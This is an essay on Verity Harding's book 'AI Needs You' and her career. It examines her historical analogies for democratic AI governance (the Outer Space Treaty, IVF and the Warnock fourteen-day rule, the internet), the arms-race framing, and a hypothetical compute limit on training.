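# Verity Harding's historical lessons for the democratic governance of AI

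## Verity Harding's career and the argument of AI Needs You

Verity Harding is a British specialist in technology policy. She was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and she now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. Her book *AI Needs You* (2024) is about the governance of AI, the laws, institutions and political decisions that determine how people build and use it. Harding prefers to compare AI with the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet rather than with the atomic bomb, a frequent comparison in public debate. She argues from these precedents that democracies can steer a powerful technology because they have done it before.

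### Government, Google and Cambridge

Harding studied history at Oxford and then went to Harvard on a scholarship. She later worked for Nick Clegg, Britain's Deputy Prime Minister from 2010 to 2015, as a special adviser (a political appointee who serves a minister). According to Pembroke College, Oxford, in *Why AI Needs You*, she held the job until 2013 and worked on digital privacy, national security and human rights.

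Published accounts of her next step disagree. Pembroke's goes straight from Clegg's office to DeepMind, omitting her years at Google. In June 2013 the government accepted the advice of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA, 2013), which vetted jobs for people leaving office, and approved her move to Google UK as Public Policy Manager, with conditions. The Wikipedia article *Verity Harding* says she started that year as Head of Security Policy. A University of Cambridge biography gives the same title without a date, and adds that the job covered online extremism and encryption in Europe. She probably joined as Public Policy Manager and was later promoted to Head of Security Policy. Wikipedia dates her arrival at DeepMind to 2016.

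In 2018 and 2019 she also belonged to the expert network that developed the first intergovernmental principles on AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She became affiliated with Cambridge in 2022, at first while still employed by DeepMind. Jesus College, where she was a research associate, listed her as on secondment from the company. That year she also founded a consultancy, Formation Advisory. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, she uses it to advise chief executives and public figures on AI strategy. So she argues for public control of AI while earning money from companies that want to use it. TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023.

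### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 DeepMind, Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit organisation called the Partnership on AI. Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In a company post, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that it would be a forum for open discussion and would help the founding companies to advance public understanding and "formulate best practices" on hard ethical questions. eWeek reported in *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* that the companies also said they would not use it to lobby governments, at least for the moment.

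The founding companies and Apple, which joined soon afterwards, initially funded the Partnership on AI with multi-year grants, and philanthropic foundations now contribute as well. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* sets out several rules meant to limit the funders' influence. Companies and non-profit organisations hold equal numbers of board seats, with Google and DeepMind sharing one. Companies usually give general support, so that they cannot pay for a particular finding. Directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide what an individual project concludes.

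Those rules protect the Partnership from its members, but nothing in its published arrangements lets it inspect a company's systems, enforce a recommendation or penalise a member that ignores one. A company could therefore help to write a best practice and then disregard it.

It is hard to say how much of this was Harding's doing. The Bennett School and the University of Cambridge both call her a co-founder, though Cambridge seems to date the founding to 2017, a year late. Suleyman's announcement does not mention her, but this proves little, since policy staff often do work that others sign. Her later role is better documented. She and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, co-chaired a 70-person working group on unfair, opaque or unaccountable systems, which the Partnership on AI announced in *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*. She also served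 as the organisation's treasurer. The Partnership has outlasted her time at DeepMind. It gained 43 members in its first full year, by DeepMind's count (2017), and the Wikipedia article *Partnership on AI* puts the total at 126 organisations in 2024.

### The Royal Free case and DeepMind Ethics & Society

While the Partnership was getting started, DeepMind ran into trouble over medical records. On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a London hospital, had signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, a DeepMind affiliate. Under the agreement, DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* (National Law Review, 2017). The records were for testing Streams, an app that checks hospital test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerts clinicians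 on their phones.

Testing ran through late 2015 and 2016. In 2016, New Scientist revealed how many records DeepMind held, and the hospital and the company replaced their first contract with a much fuller one. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data in England, then told the hospital that its legal justification for sharing the records was not valid, as ITPro reported in *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*.

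The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued its ruling on 3 July 2017. Its statement, *Royal Free – Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law*, held that the Trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The Trust had not adequately informed patients that their data would be used in a test. It also had not shown that a trial of one app needed 1.6 million records, according to *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* on the lawyers' blog Inside Privacy. The ICO asked the Trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit.

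The finding was against the hospital, not DeepMind, because the Act placed its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. DeepMind counted as a "processor" that acted on the Trust's instructions. The company still accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules around patient data and had thought too much about clinicians and too little about patients and the public.

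Harding has no documented role in any of this and has made no known public comment on it. She moved to DeepMind after the data agreement, if Wikipedia's date is right. The company's apology carries only the names of Suleyman and Dominic King.

Three months to the day after the ruling, Harding and her colleague Sean Legassick launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. SiliconANGLE (2017), in *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit*, presented the launch as a response to the scandal. But Wired's report, *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, said the unit had been in development for 18 months, so work on it began around the spring of 2016, well before the ruling but in the same year as the New Scientist story. The case may have influenced the unit without causing it. The October launch post said that society's priorities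 must shape AI, which is close to Suleyman and King's promise in July to "serve society's priorities and not outrun them".

Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, said the unit aimed to help engineers put ethics into practice and to help society "anticipate and direct" AI's effects. They ran it with about eight DeepMind employees, planned to grow to 25 within a year, and drew on six outside fellows whom DeepMind did not pay. The unit could conduct and fund research and publish principles. The launch post mentions no power to stop or change a product. Silicon Republic (2017), in *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society*, distinguished the unit from the AI Ethics Board, which Google had promised when it bought DeepMind and whose members and discussions remained secret.

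Harding's Jesus College biography contains a clue to what became of the unit. It describes her "Policy and Partnerships team" as a research and engagement unit that she founded to explore AI's "real-world impacts", almost exactly as the launch post had described Ethics & Society. DeepMind may have folded the unit into the policy department, or the biography may conflate the two.

### The argument of the book

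"Technology is not value neutral", Legassick and Harding wrote in that launch post, and *AI Needs You* starts from the same idea. AI systems reflect the people who make them and the data that people produce. When a system discriminates, the cause usually lies in human records and decisions. AI "is not human", Harding writes, "But it is us." If human choices shape the technology, different choices could have produced a different one, so it makes sense to ask who gets to choose.

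Harding argues that democratic governments and their citizens have already set limits and purposes for technologies that looked at least as daunting in their day as AI does now. She concludes that politicians and ordinary people can shape AI too, and should not leave the job to the companies that build it.

Harding's argument depends mostly on its historical precedents, because the claim that technology embodies choices does not show that voters or parliaments will get to make them. A handful of firms might make them all. The precedents support her conclusion only if AI resembles the older technologies in the ways that made those governable.

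Harding's historical examples also support one half of her conclusion, that politicians can direct a technology, better than the other half, about what citizens without office can do. In the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, notices a "great man of history" strand in a book addressed to "you". In Harding's telling, space policy depended on three American presidents, the IVF settlement owed much to the philosopher Mary Warnock and to Margaret Thatcher, and Al Gore, then a senator, was pivotal for the internet. Harding herself lists strong political leadership among her lessons.

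*AI Needs You* opens with "Shadow Self". The next chapter, "Peace and War", covers space exploration and the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 UN treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and national claims to territory in space. "Science and Scrutiny" covers IVF and the Warnock Committee, the British government inquiry of 1982 to 1984 into IVF and embryo research, which Harding calls the Warnock Commission. "Purpose and Profit" covers the internet before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and "Trust and Terror" covers it afterwards. The book closes with "Lessons from History". Harding's publisher, Princeton University Press, draws one aspiration from each of the four historical chapters: AI should be peaceful in its intent, accept limits, serve "purpose, not profit", and rest on public trust.

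Reviewers were mostly warm. In the Guardian, Gaby Hinsliff called the book "timely and fascinating" and agreed that the public should have a say. John Thornhill of the Financial Times described Harding as "bilingual in politics and tech", and Sue Halpern, in the New York Review of Books, found her account of the older debates "eminently readable". The publisher, Princeton University Press, chose these quotations for its page of praise for the book. Princeton also quotes the trade magazine Kirkus Reviews, which called Harding's arguments "compelling and engaging", but leaves out the reviewer's doubt about whether global talks on AI could happen at all, given that Russia was unwilling to discuss anything and China wanted to dominate the field.

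### The choice of cases

Chesterman objects to Harding's method. She takes her precedents from the years after the Second World War, a cut-off he calls "somewhat arbitrary", and mostly from the United States and Britain. He admires the book's attack on public passivity but finds these "curious examples" to use in arguing for wider participation.

The narrow geography of these cases matters because most countries are in a different position. Chesterman cites a United Nations advisory body that found more than a hundred states had joined none of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. Most of those states lack the kind of leverage over AI that two rich allies, home to much of the relevant science, had over space and embryo research.

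The cut-off in time removes evidence both for and against Harding's argument. Chesterman's essay also reviews *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2023), in which the historian Waqar Zaidi studies campaigns between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. The campaigns had serious backing, much of it British and American, but they failed, leaving only modest forms of oversight. Including them would make a history of attempts to control powerful technologies much less encouraging. But in *Power and Progress* (2023), the third book under review, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers and citizens in early industrial societies organised and forced a fairer sharing of the gains from new machines. That episode would have helped Harding because it involves ordinary people, who are rather scarce in her own cases.

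Harding's three precedents include more than one case in which democracies successfully governed a powerful new technology. A single success is enough to refute the claim that they cannot, and much of the fatalism about AI amounts to roughly that claim.

Harding's cases show that democracies can govern a new technology well, but they can't be used to estimate how likely success is. She chose technologies whose governance went mostly well, though her second internet chapter is largely about surveillance and broken trust. A sample chosen this way would look much the same whether democracies succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten, so estimating the odds would also require counting the failures.

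It is also a weak guide to causes. Even if determined leadership was present in every success, it may also have been present in the failures, and nobody can check without studying them. Zaidi's internationalists had conviction and still failed. Harding may have good reason to leave out atomic energy. Chesterman points out that it depends on specific, unevenly distributed materials and that bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, none of which is true of AI in the same way. Yet those differences ought to have made atomic energy easier to control, and the campaign for international control failed anyway.

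## The space race, the Outer Space Treaty and the AI arms race

Harding's first precedent is the space race, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to reach orbit and then the Moon. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and many American politicians came to believe that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, but by late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. In an interview for Cambridge University's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), Harding traces the whole space race to this "misleading Cold War narrative". She is right about the missiles, but the Soviet Union did lead in launching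 satellites.

As president, Kennedy at first played up the rivalry. In 1961 he told Congress that achievement in space was part of a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny", according to The New Republic's *The Tragedy of the New Space Race*. But he also wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about sharing the costs and dangers of space exploration. In September 1963 he publicly proposed a joint mission to the Moon at the United Nations, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. He was assassinated two months later, the joint mission never happened, and American astronauts landed on their own in 1969.

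A more modest idea fared better in October 1963, when the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. Its resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), began by welcoming statements from both superpowers that they did not intend to put such weapons there. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) gives much of the credit to Raymond Garthoff, an American official who had worked on the idea with his Soviet counterpart.

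The resolution had no legal force. By early 1966 both countries were close to landing probes on the Moon, and American officials worried that someone would claim territory there before any law forbade it. Buono describes the negotiations that followed in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and each superpower submitted a draft in June. The American ambassador later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent of the treaty before talks began, partly because both had copied passages from earlier UN resolutions and the 1959 treaty on Antarctica. They argued over inspections and access to satellite-tracking stations, then traded concessions. The General Assembly approved the Outer Space Treaty unanimously in December. Governments began signing it on 27 January 1967, and it came into force that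 October, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Outer Space Treaty*.

### What the treaty bans and what it leaves legal

The treaty bans countries from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. No country may claim territory in space.

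Most other military activity remained legal. A country may put conventional weapons in orbit, develop weapons to destroy satellites, and use satellites for spying or guiding weapons on Earth. It may also fire a nuclear missile through space at a target on the ground, because the missile does not stay in space. Buono writes that India's delegation called the failure to cover conventional weapons "disastrous", but the superpowers did not change the text. West argues in *Peace in space is a fiction we can't afford* that governments have since stretched the word "peace" to cover almost anything, including blowing up satellites.

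Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead partway round the Earth in orbit and then drop it on a target. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that this did not violate the ban because the missile did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it plainly did, but the Johnson administration preferred not to quarrel over a weapon it considered inferior to ordinary missiles.

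Enforcement was also weak. The treaty allows countries to visit each other's installations on the Moon, though none existed at the time, but it does not allow them to inspect satellites, where a hidden bomb would be. When senators raised this, Cyrus Vance, a senior official, conceded that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States noticing, but said that so few would not matter. Missiles on land and in submarines were also cheaper and more effective.

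Sceptics therefore see the treaty as an easy bargain in which the superpowers gave up something neither wanted. The historian Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping space free of weapons. Hal Brands, another historian, argues that it helped make later arms-control agreements possible. The sceptics better explain why the two governments signed. But a promise that was easy to make can still be useful if it stops a later government from changing its mind, and as far as anyone knows, no country has stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit since.

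### From orbit to autonomous weapons

Harding infers that rivals can agree on limits while they are still competing. Her book describes AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman replies that neither was ever truly blank. His point may support her argument, because the treaty's drafters moved quickly in 1966 by copying from existing texts. Harding also would rather use existing institutions better than create many new ones.

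The treaty supports a limited version of Harding's inference. The two governments agreed on limits while they kept racing to the Moon, but they did not agree to slow the race. Kennedy's proposal for a joint mission, which would have required them to share the work, failed. The 1967 treaty therefore offers little support for the hope that governments will agree to slow the development of AI.

Despite her analogy, Harding said in the November 2023 interview that a UN treaty on AI was unlikely. She proposed the narrower targets of working together on AI for climate science and refusing the technology's worst abuses, "such as lethal autonomous weapons". As usually defined, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. Harding's book compares them directly with nuclear weapons in orbit.

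Governments have since tested that comparison. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most favoured binding law, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision needed consensus. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties have not yet decided whether the eventual rules will be legally binding.

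This result is weak, but not fatal to Harding's argument. The 1963 resolution on weapons in orbit was not binding either, and the treaty followed a little over three years later. But the superpowers' consent is missing in Geneva. In 1963 the two countries capable of putting bombs in orbit had already said that they would not, and the rest of the world endorsed their restraint. In 2026 the countries with the most advanced technology are withholding that consent. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes both the United States and China as abandoning efforts to limit AI warfare. The closer parallel from the 1960s may be India's request for a ban on conventional weapons in space, which the superpowers ignored because they wanted to keep their options open.

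Autonomous weapons are also useful now, while bombs in orbit never were. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy a target without explicit human permission, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Armies can give up a weapon much more easily before they rely on it.

### Where AI differs from space

A reviewer in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, raises the related objection that only two relatively stable powers could reach space in the 1960s, whereas today's international order is more chaotic. Harding denies that AI is a contest between two superpowers, and in 2026 she began calling for other countries to act together. That is a reasonable answer to people who think only the United States and China matter, but it makes the treaty a worse model. Two governments wrote most of the 1967 text, and if AI has many important players, a similar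 agreement would need many more signatures before it restrained anyone.

Private companies add to the number. Chesterman points out that Elon Musk now dominates the American space programme. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that commercial firms have become as powerful as governments in space and that the treaty belongs to an earlier era. But the treaty is still useful here, since it makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. Governments could adopt the same rule for AI, but they would start from a weaker position. Governments ran the space programmes when they wrote the treaty, whereas Chesterman notes that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index counted in 2022.

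Verification is the hardest of the three problems. A rocket launch is visible from far away, and the Americans were improving their ability to detect weapons in orbit. Whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire can depend on its software, which its owner could change after an inspection. Vance's argument that a little cheating would not matter is also less reassuring when anyone can copy forbidden software onto thousands of machines. Harding offers no solution in her 2023 interview or her 2026 interview with WIRED. The best reply from her precedent is that governments signed the treaty in 1967 without being able to inspect satellites, but they did so because little was at stake if someone cheated.

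### How a race can create itself

Harding also uses the space race in her campaign against describing AI as an arms race that either the United States or China must win. She runs that campaign from AIxGEO, which does research, brings together people who want a more cooperative approach, and publicises their work, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*.

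In an interview with Joel Khalili of WIRED, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026), Harding attributed the arms race framing to two groups. Some people sincerely believed that AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands and that democracies should therefore control it. Others disliked regulation and found China a convenient "bogeyman". She said the idea became accepted wisdom after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were also making people think about borders and weapons. The idea predates ChatGPT, however. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, which Chesterman cites as an example of such talk, came out in 2018, and Harding said in 2023 that the idea had been spreading for several years.

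Her main claim is that the arms race framing is self-fulfilling. She told the BCG Henderson Institute, in *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, that "we're making it true by using the analogy". If American leaders believe in a finish line and fear that China will cross it first, they will try not to slow down and will avoid any cooperation that might help China speed up. Chinese leaders will see this, conclude that they are in a race, and do the same, which will confirm what the Americans believed. Since nobody knows where the finish line is, nobody knows when it would be safe to stop. The only rule left, Harding writes in an essay quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

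Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reach much the same conclusion using the "security dilemma", a standard idea in international relations in which one country arms itself for defence, another sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. They add that leads in AI tend not to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but competitors could see from its success what to aim for. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. The leader may therefore speed up the rival it fears by racing ahead. They admit that leads in some fields, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades.

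The missile gap is good evidence for part of Harding's claim, because a false belief about a rival's strength did intensify a real competition. But Kennedy kept expanding the American missile force even after the photographs had disproved the gap. Domestic pressures may explain this. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of an essay by the war historian Lawrence Freedman, such pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as real strategic need does.

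The space race also counts against the stronger version of her argument, that arms-race language makes cooperation impossible. Kennedy talked about a battle between freedom and tyranny, yet the superpowers still agreed on limits in the Outer Space Treaty a few years later. Harding does not need to go that far. She told Khalili that competition is normal and can exist alongside cooperation, and The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* quotes her as saying that there is "some truth" in the arms-race story. Her defensible claim is that the framing makes cooperation less likely, though nobody has measured by how much.

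Freedman's essay appeared in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, AIxGEO's first anthology, which the Bennett School of Public Policy published on 29 June 2026. Its twelve contributors include Harding, the economist Diane Coyle, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, cites aviation as an industry that has combined strict testing and shared safety standards with innovation. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, who were special envoys for the Paris AI summit, want governments to judge AI policy by its practical results for the public. The contributors challenge the arms-race framing, as would be expected in an anthology from AIxGEO, which exists to do so.

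### The case for winning

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It says that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused to work on safety, it might end up subject to AI controlled by China. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, shares the concern about China, saying that falling behind it on AI would mean falling behind everywhere.

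Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race had an obvious moment of victory, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and that AI has no equivalent. The security case for leading in AI does not depend on such a moment, however. Even a temporary lead can matter a great deal if a war happens during it, and democracies have good reason not to want an authoritarian rival to hold that lead.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think-tank, opposes arms control for AI. It argues that China wants such agreements because it intends to cheat. In its view, American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not comply. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. Senators made the same complaint about the Outer Space Treaty,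 which Strom Thurmond said would be "nothing more than a scrap of paper" to Moscow.

Thurmond's fear about orbital nuclear weapons has not come true, but the treaty was a favourable case. The think-tank's argument is strong against any promise that a government could gain from breaking in secret. It is much weaker against agreements that both sides have their own reasons to keep, such as sharing information about accidents, which are closer to what Harding usually proposes. She says she has worked on national security and is not naive about it, but complains that the race has crowded out everything else. Her complaint gained some support when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to adopt AI faster and said that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

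### A coalition of middle powers

Harding thinks the framing particularly harms middle powers. If they accept that AI is a race between two superpowers, she told Khalili, they become small pieces on one side of somebody else's chessboard. She wants them to form a coalition for leverage and scale, and suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK as possible members, but she named contributions for only three of the six. Her AIxGEO colleague Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes strengths in the supply chain that the other three could contribute.

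| Country | What it could bring | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Critical minerals | Harding |
| India | Scale and widespread use of technology | Harding |
| UK | Talent and an advanced start-up sector | Harding |
| France | Materials for light-based AI chip components, from the company Soitec | Inferred from Liu |
| Japan | Chemicals for making chips | Inferred from Liu |
| South Korea | Purified silicon, of which it and Germany supply China with about 69 per cent | Inferred from Liu |

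Harding supports some national capacity in Britain and Europe, but she considers it unrealistic for every country to build all of its own AI technology. The coalition is one alternative. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four approaches. A middle power could also specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

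Those alternatives are a problem for Harding because each member might do better on its own. Canada could sell its minerals to Washington in return for special treatment, and the coalition would lose that leverage. Members may also use their advantages against each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu uses the episode to show that economic pressure can backfire, but it is also a difficulty for Harding because both countries are on her list. The list also omits the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips.

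The treaty negotiations of 1966 give some idea of what such countries can achieve. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted a tracking station for one signatory to offer the same access to all. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had agreements with the United States about stations on their territory, objected strongly, and the Soviet Union eventually gave way. Brazil also succeeded in moving a promise that space exploration would benefit all countries from the preamble into the treaty's first article, though nobody defined what the promise required. The countries that objected over tracking stations had territory the superpowers needed, but they also had the support of the United States. India asked for a ban on conventional weapons in space without the support of either superpower, and the treaty did not include one.

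## Embryo research and the internet as models for making rules

Harding's second precedent is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them with sperm in a laboratory dish and transfer an embryo to her womb. On 25 July 1978, in Oldham in northern England, Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived this way. The public argument grew as Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who had developed the technique with Jean Purdy, treated many more women. According to *Infertility*, a book chapter on Mary Warnock's involvement, the Daily Mail offered to raise money for a research building, then withdrew its support once people began to debate the morality of the work seriously.

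Much of the argument concerned embryos that would never be placed in a womb. IVF often produced more embryos than a patient needed, and scientists wanted to study the extra ones, partly because the treatment usually failed. British law set no limit on how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive.

### The Warnock Committee and the fourteen-day rule

In July 1982 the government appointed the Warnock Committee to propose rules. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, and it took evidence from medical bodies, religious groups, campaigners and members of the public. It was a departmental inquiry with two years to finish, though Harding has called it a Royal Commission, which has higher status. Warnock was "completely ignorant" about early human development, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, and relied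 on the biologist Anne McLaren, a committee member, to explain it.

The committee reported in July 1984. It recommended that a new authority should license both IVF and embryo research, and that keeping or using an embryo for research more than fourteen days after fertilisation should be a crime. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule* describes a divided committee that quickly came to agree on the need for research. However, three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos specially for it.

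The 14-day limit had some basis in biology. At about fifteen days a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Until then the embryo can split into twins and has no trace of a nervous system. But Warnock wanted the law to set the limit in days, because scientists could argue about whether an embryo had reached a particular stage of development. "Everyone can count up to 14", she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

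A line like this can win consent from people who disagree about what an embryo is. The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo and declined to rule on when a human life begins to matter morally, so it did not challenge anyone's deeper beliefs. Scientists who saw only a cluster of cells accepted a limit they thought unnecessary, and in return they knew exactly what they could do without being prosecuted. Doubters got an assurance that allowing research on five-day embryos would not lead to allowing it on five-week ones. People who believed that an embryo has a full right to life from fertilisation got very little, and many continued to oppose the rule.

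Parliament came close to banning all embryo research in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP. The bill's opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay it until it ran out of time. Two medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing scheme that applied the fourteen-day limit before any law required it, while scientists and patients campaigned for research. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. MPs backed research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. The licensing authority it created, the HFEA, began work in 1991.

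The fourteen-day limit was probably necessary to get Warnock's proposals through Parliament, but five years of campaigning, a working licensing scheme and a medical advance also helped. MPs already knew about the proposed limit in 1985, and most of those who voted still preferred a ban. Warnock's later claim, reported by BioEdge, that the limit was "the only reason" her proposals got through is therefore too strong.

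American experience supports the same conclusion. A fourteen-day limit, based on much the same biology, settled the matter in Britain but not in the United States. An ethics board advising the US government proposed the limit in 1979, five years before the Warnock report, but Congress never enacted it. American committees later cited the Warnock report repeatedly, yet the country still has no comprehensive federal law on embryo research because of entrenched opposition from anti-abortion campaigners, according to a talk summarised by Louisa Ghevaert Associates, a law firm.

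### What Harding takes from IVF

Harding finds the embryo debates more like today's arguments about AI than any of her other cases. She writes that people in the 1970s and 1980s feared the power of companies and a future they could not predict, and worried about "what it means to be a human". She draws four lessons from Britain's response. Governments should hand a hard question to an inquiry of mixed membership, with scientists in a minority. They should set some firm limits, and license research within those limits and let it proceed. They should also expect the industry to benefit, because people will accept a technology if they trust the rules around it. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) credited "the guiding hand of government" with producing regimes on which "further innovation was possible".

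Decent evidence supports the last of these. A clinical embryologist who co-wrote the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* credits the fourteen-day rule with giving the profession "absolute credibility". But Harding originally planned a fourth case, Europe's ban on genetically modified crops, which has no chapter in the finished book. In that case, strict rules did not reassure the public enough for an industry to grow. The two cases suggest that rules earn trust when people already want what the technology offers, as infertile couples wanted children.

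This is close to Chesterman's main objection. He points out that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, which made it easier to debate and set limits on anything beyond it. AI has no single goal. The same model can write a school essay, screen job applicants and look for weaknesses in a bank's software, and a limit that makes sense for one of those uses may be useless for the others. The objection seriously weakens the idea that one inquiry could set a single limit for AI, but it doesn't weaken Harding's case for mixed inquiries, which could work on almost any subject.

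Speed is another difficulty. In *Book Review*, written for Exeter Cathedral, Williams worries about how long Britain took and about relying on one country's example for a global industry. Twelve years passed between Louise Brown's birth and the Act, and the same interval from the release of ChatGPT would end in 2034.

For a long time, the fourteen-day rule also stopped no experiment that anyone could do. In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for two weeks. Two teams reached about thirteen days in 2016, and pressure to extend the limit has grown since. In May 2026 BioEdge reported a British bioethicist's call for a limit of 28 days. Scientists can now also build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists among the developments outpacing the law. These structures have no fertilisation date from which to count the days.

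The settlement also did not decide who would profit from IVF, which shows that a country can regulate the science of a technology well while leaving its business model largely alone. Warnock expected the National Health Service to provide enough IVF, but *Finance and fertility forty years after Warnock* (2025) describes IVF as one of the most privatised areas of medicine, with private equity firms buying up clinics.

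### A fourteen-day rule for AI

Parliament could set an equally simple limit on AI by banning the use of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and the amount of computation used is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day. The limit would therefore allow about 29 million chip-days, or 300,000 chips running for a little over three months. An inspector could check a data centre's records for compliance, much as the HFEA checks a laboratory's.

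| What the law must settle | Embryo research | The imagined AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| The thing it covers | A live human embryo outside the body | A model, and perhaps every later model built from it |
| When counting starts | When egg and sperm are mixed | At the first training run, or at that of an older model it builds on |
| The unit | Days | Arithmetic operations |
| What is illegal past the limit | Keeping or using the embryo | More training, and perhaps running or selling the model |
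| Who answers for a breach | The laboratory and its staff | The developer, the data centre's owner or both |
| Where it applies | Britain | Britain, though the developer may train elsewhere |

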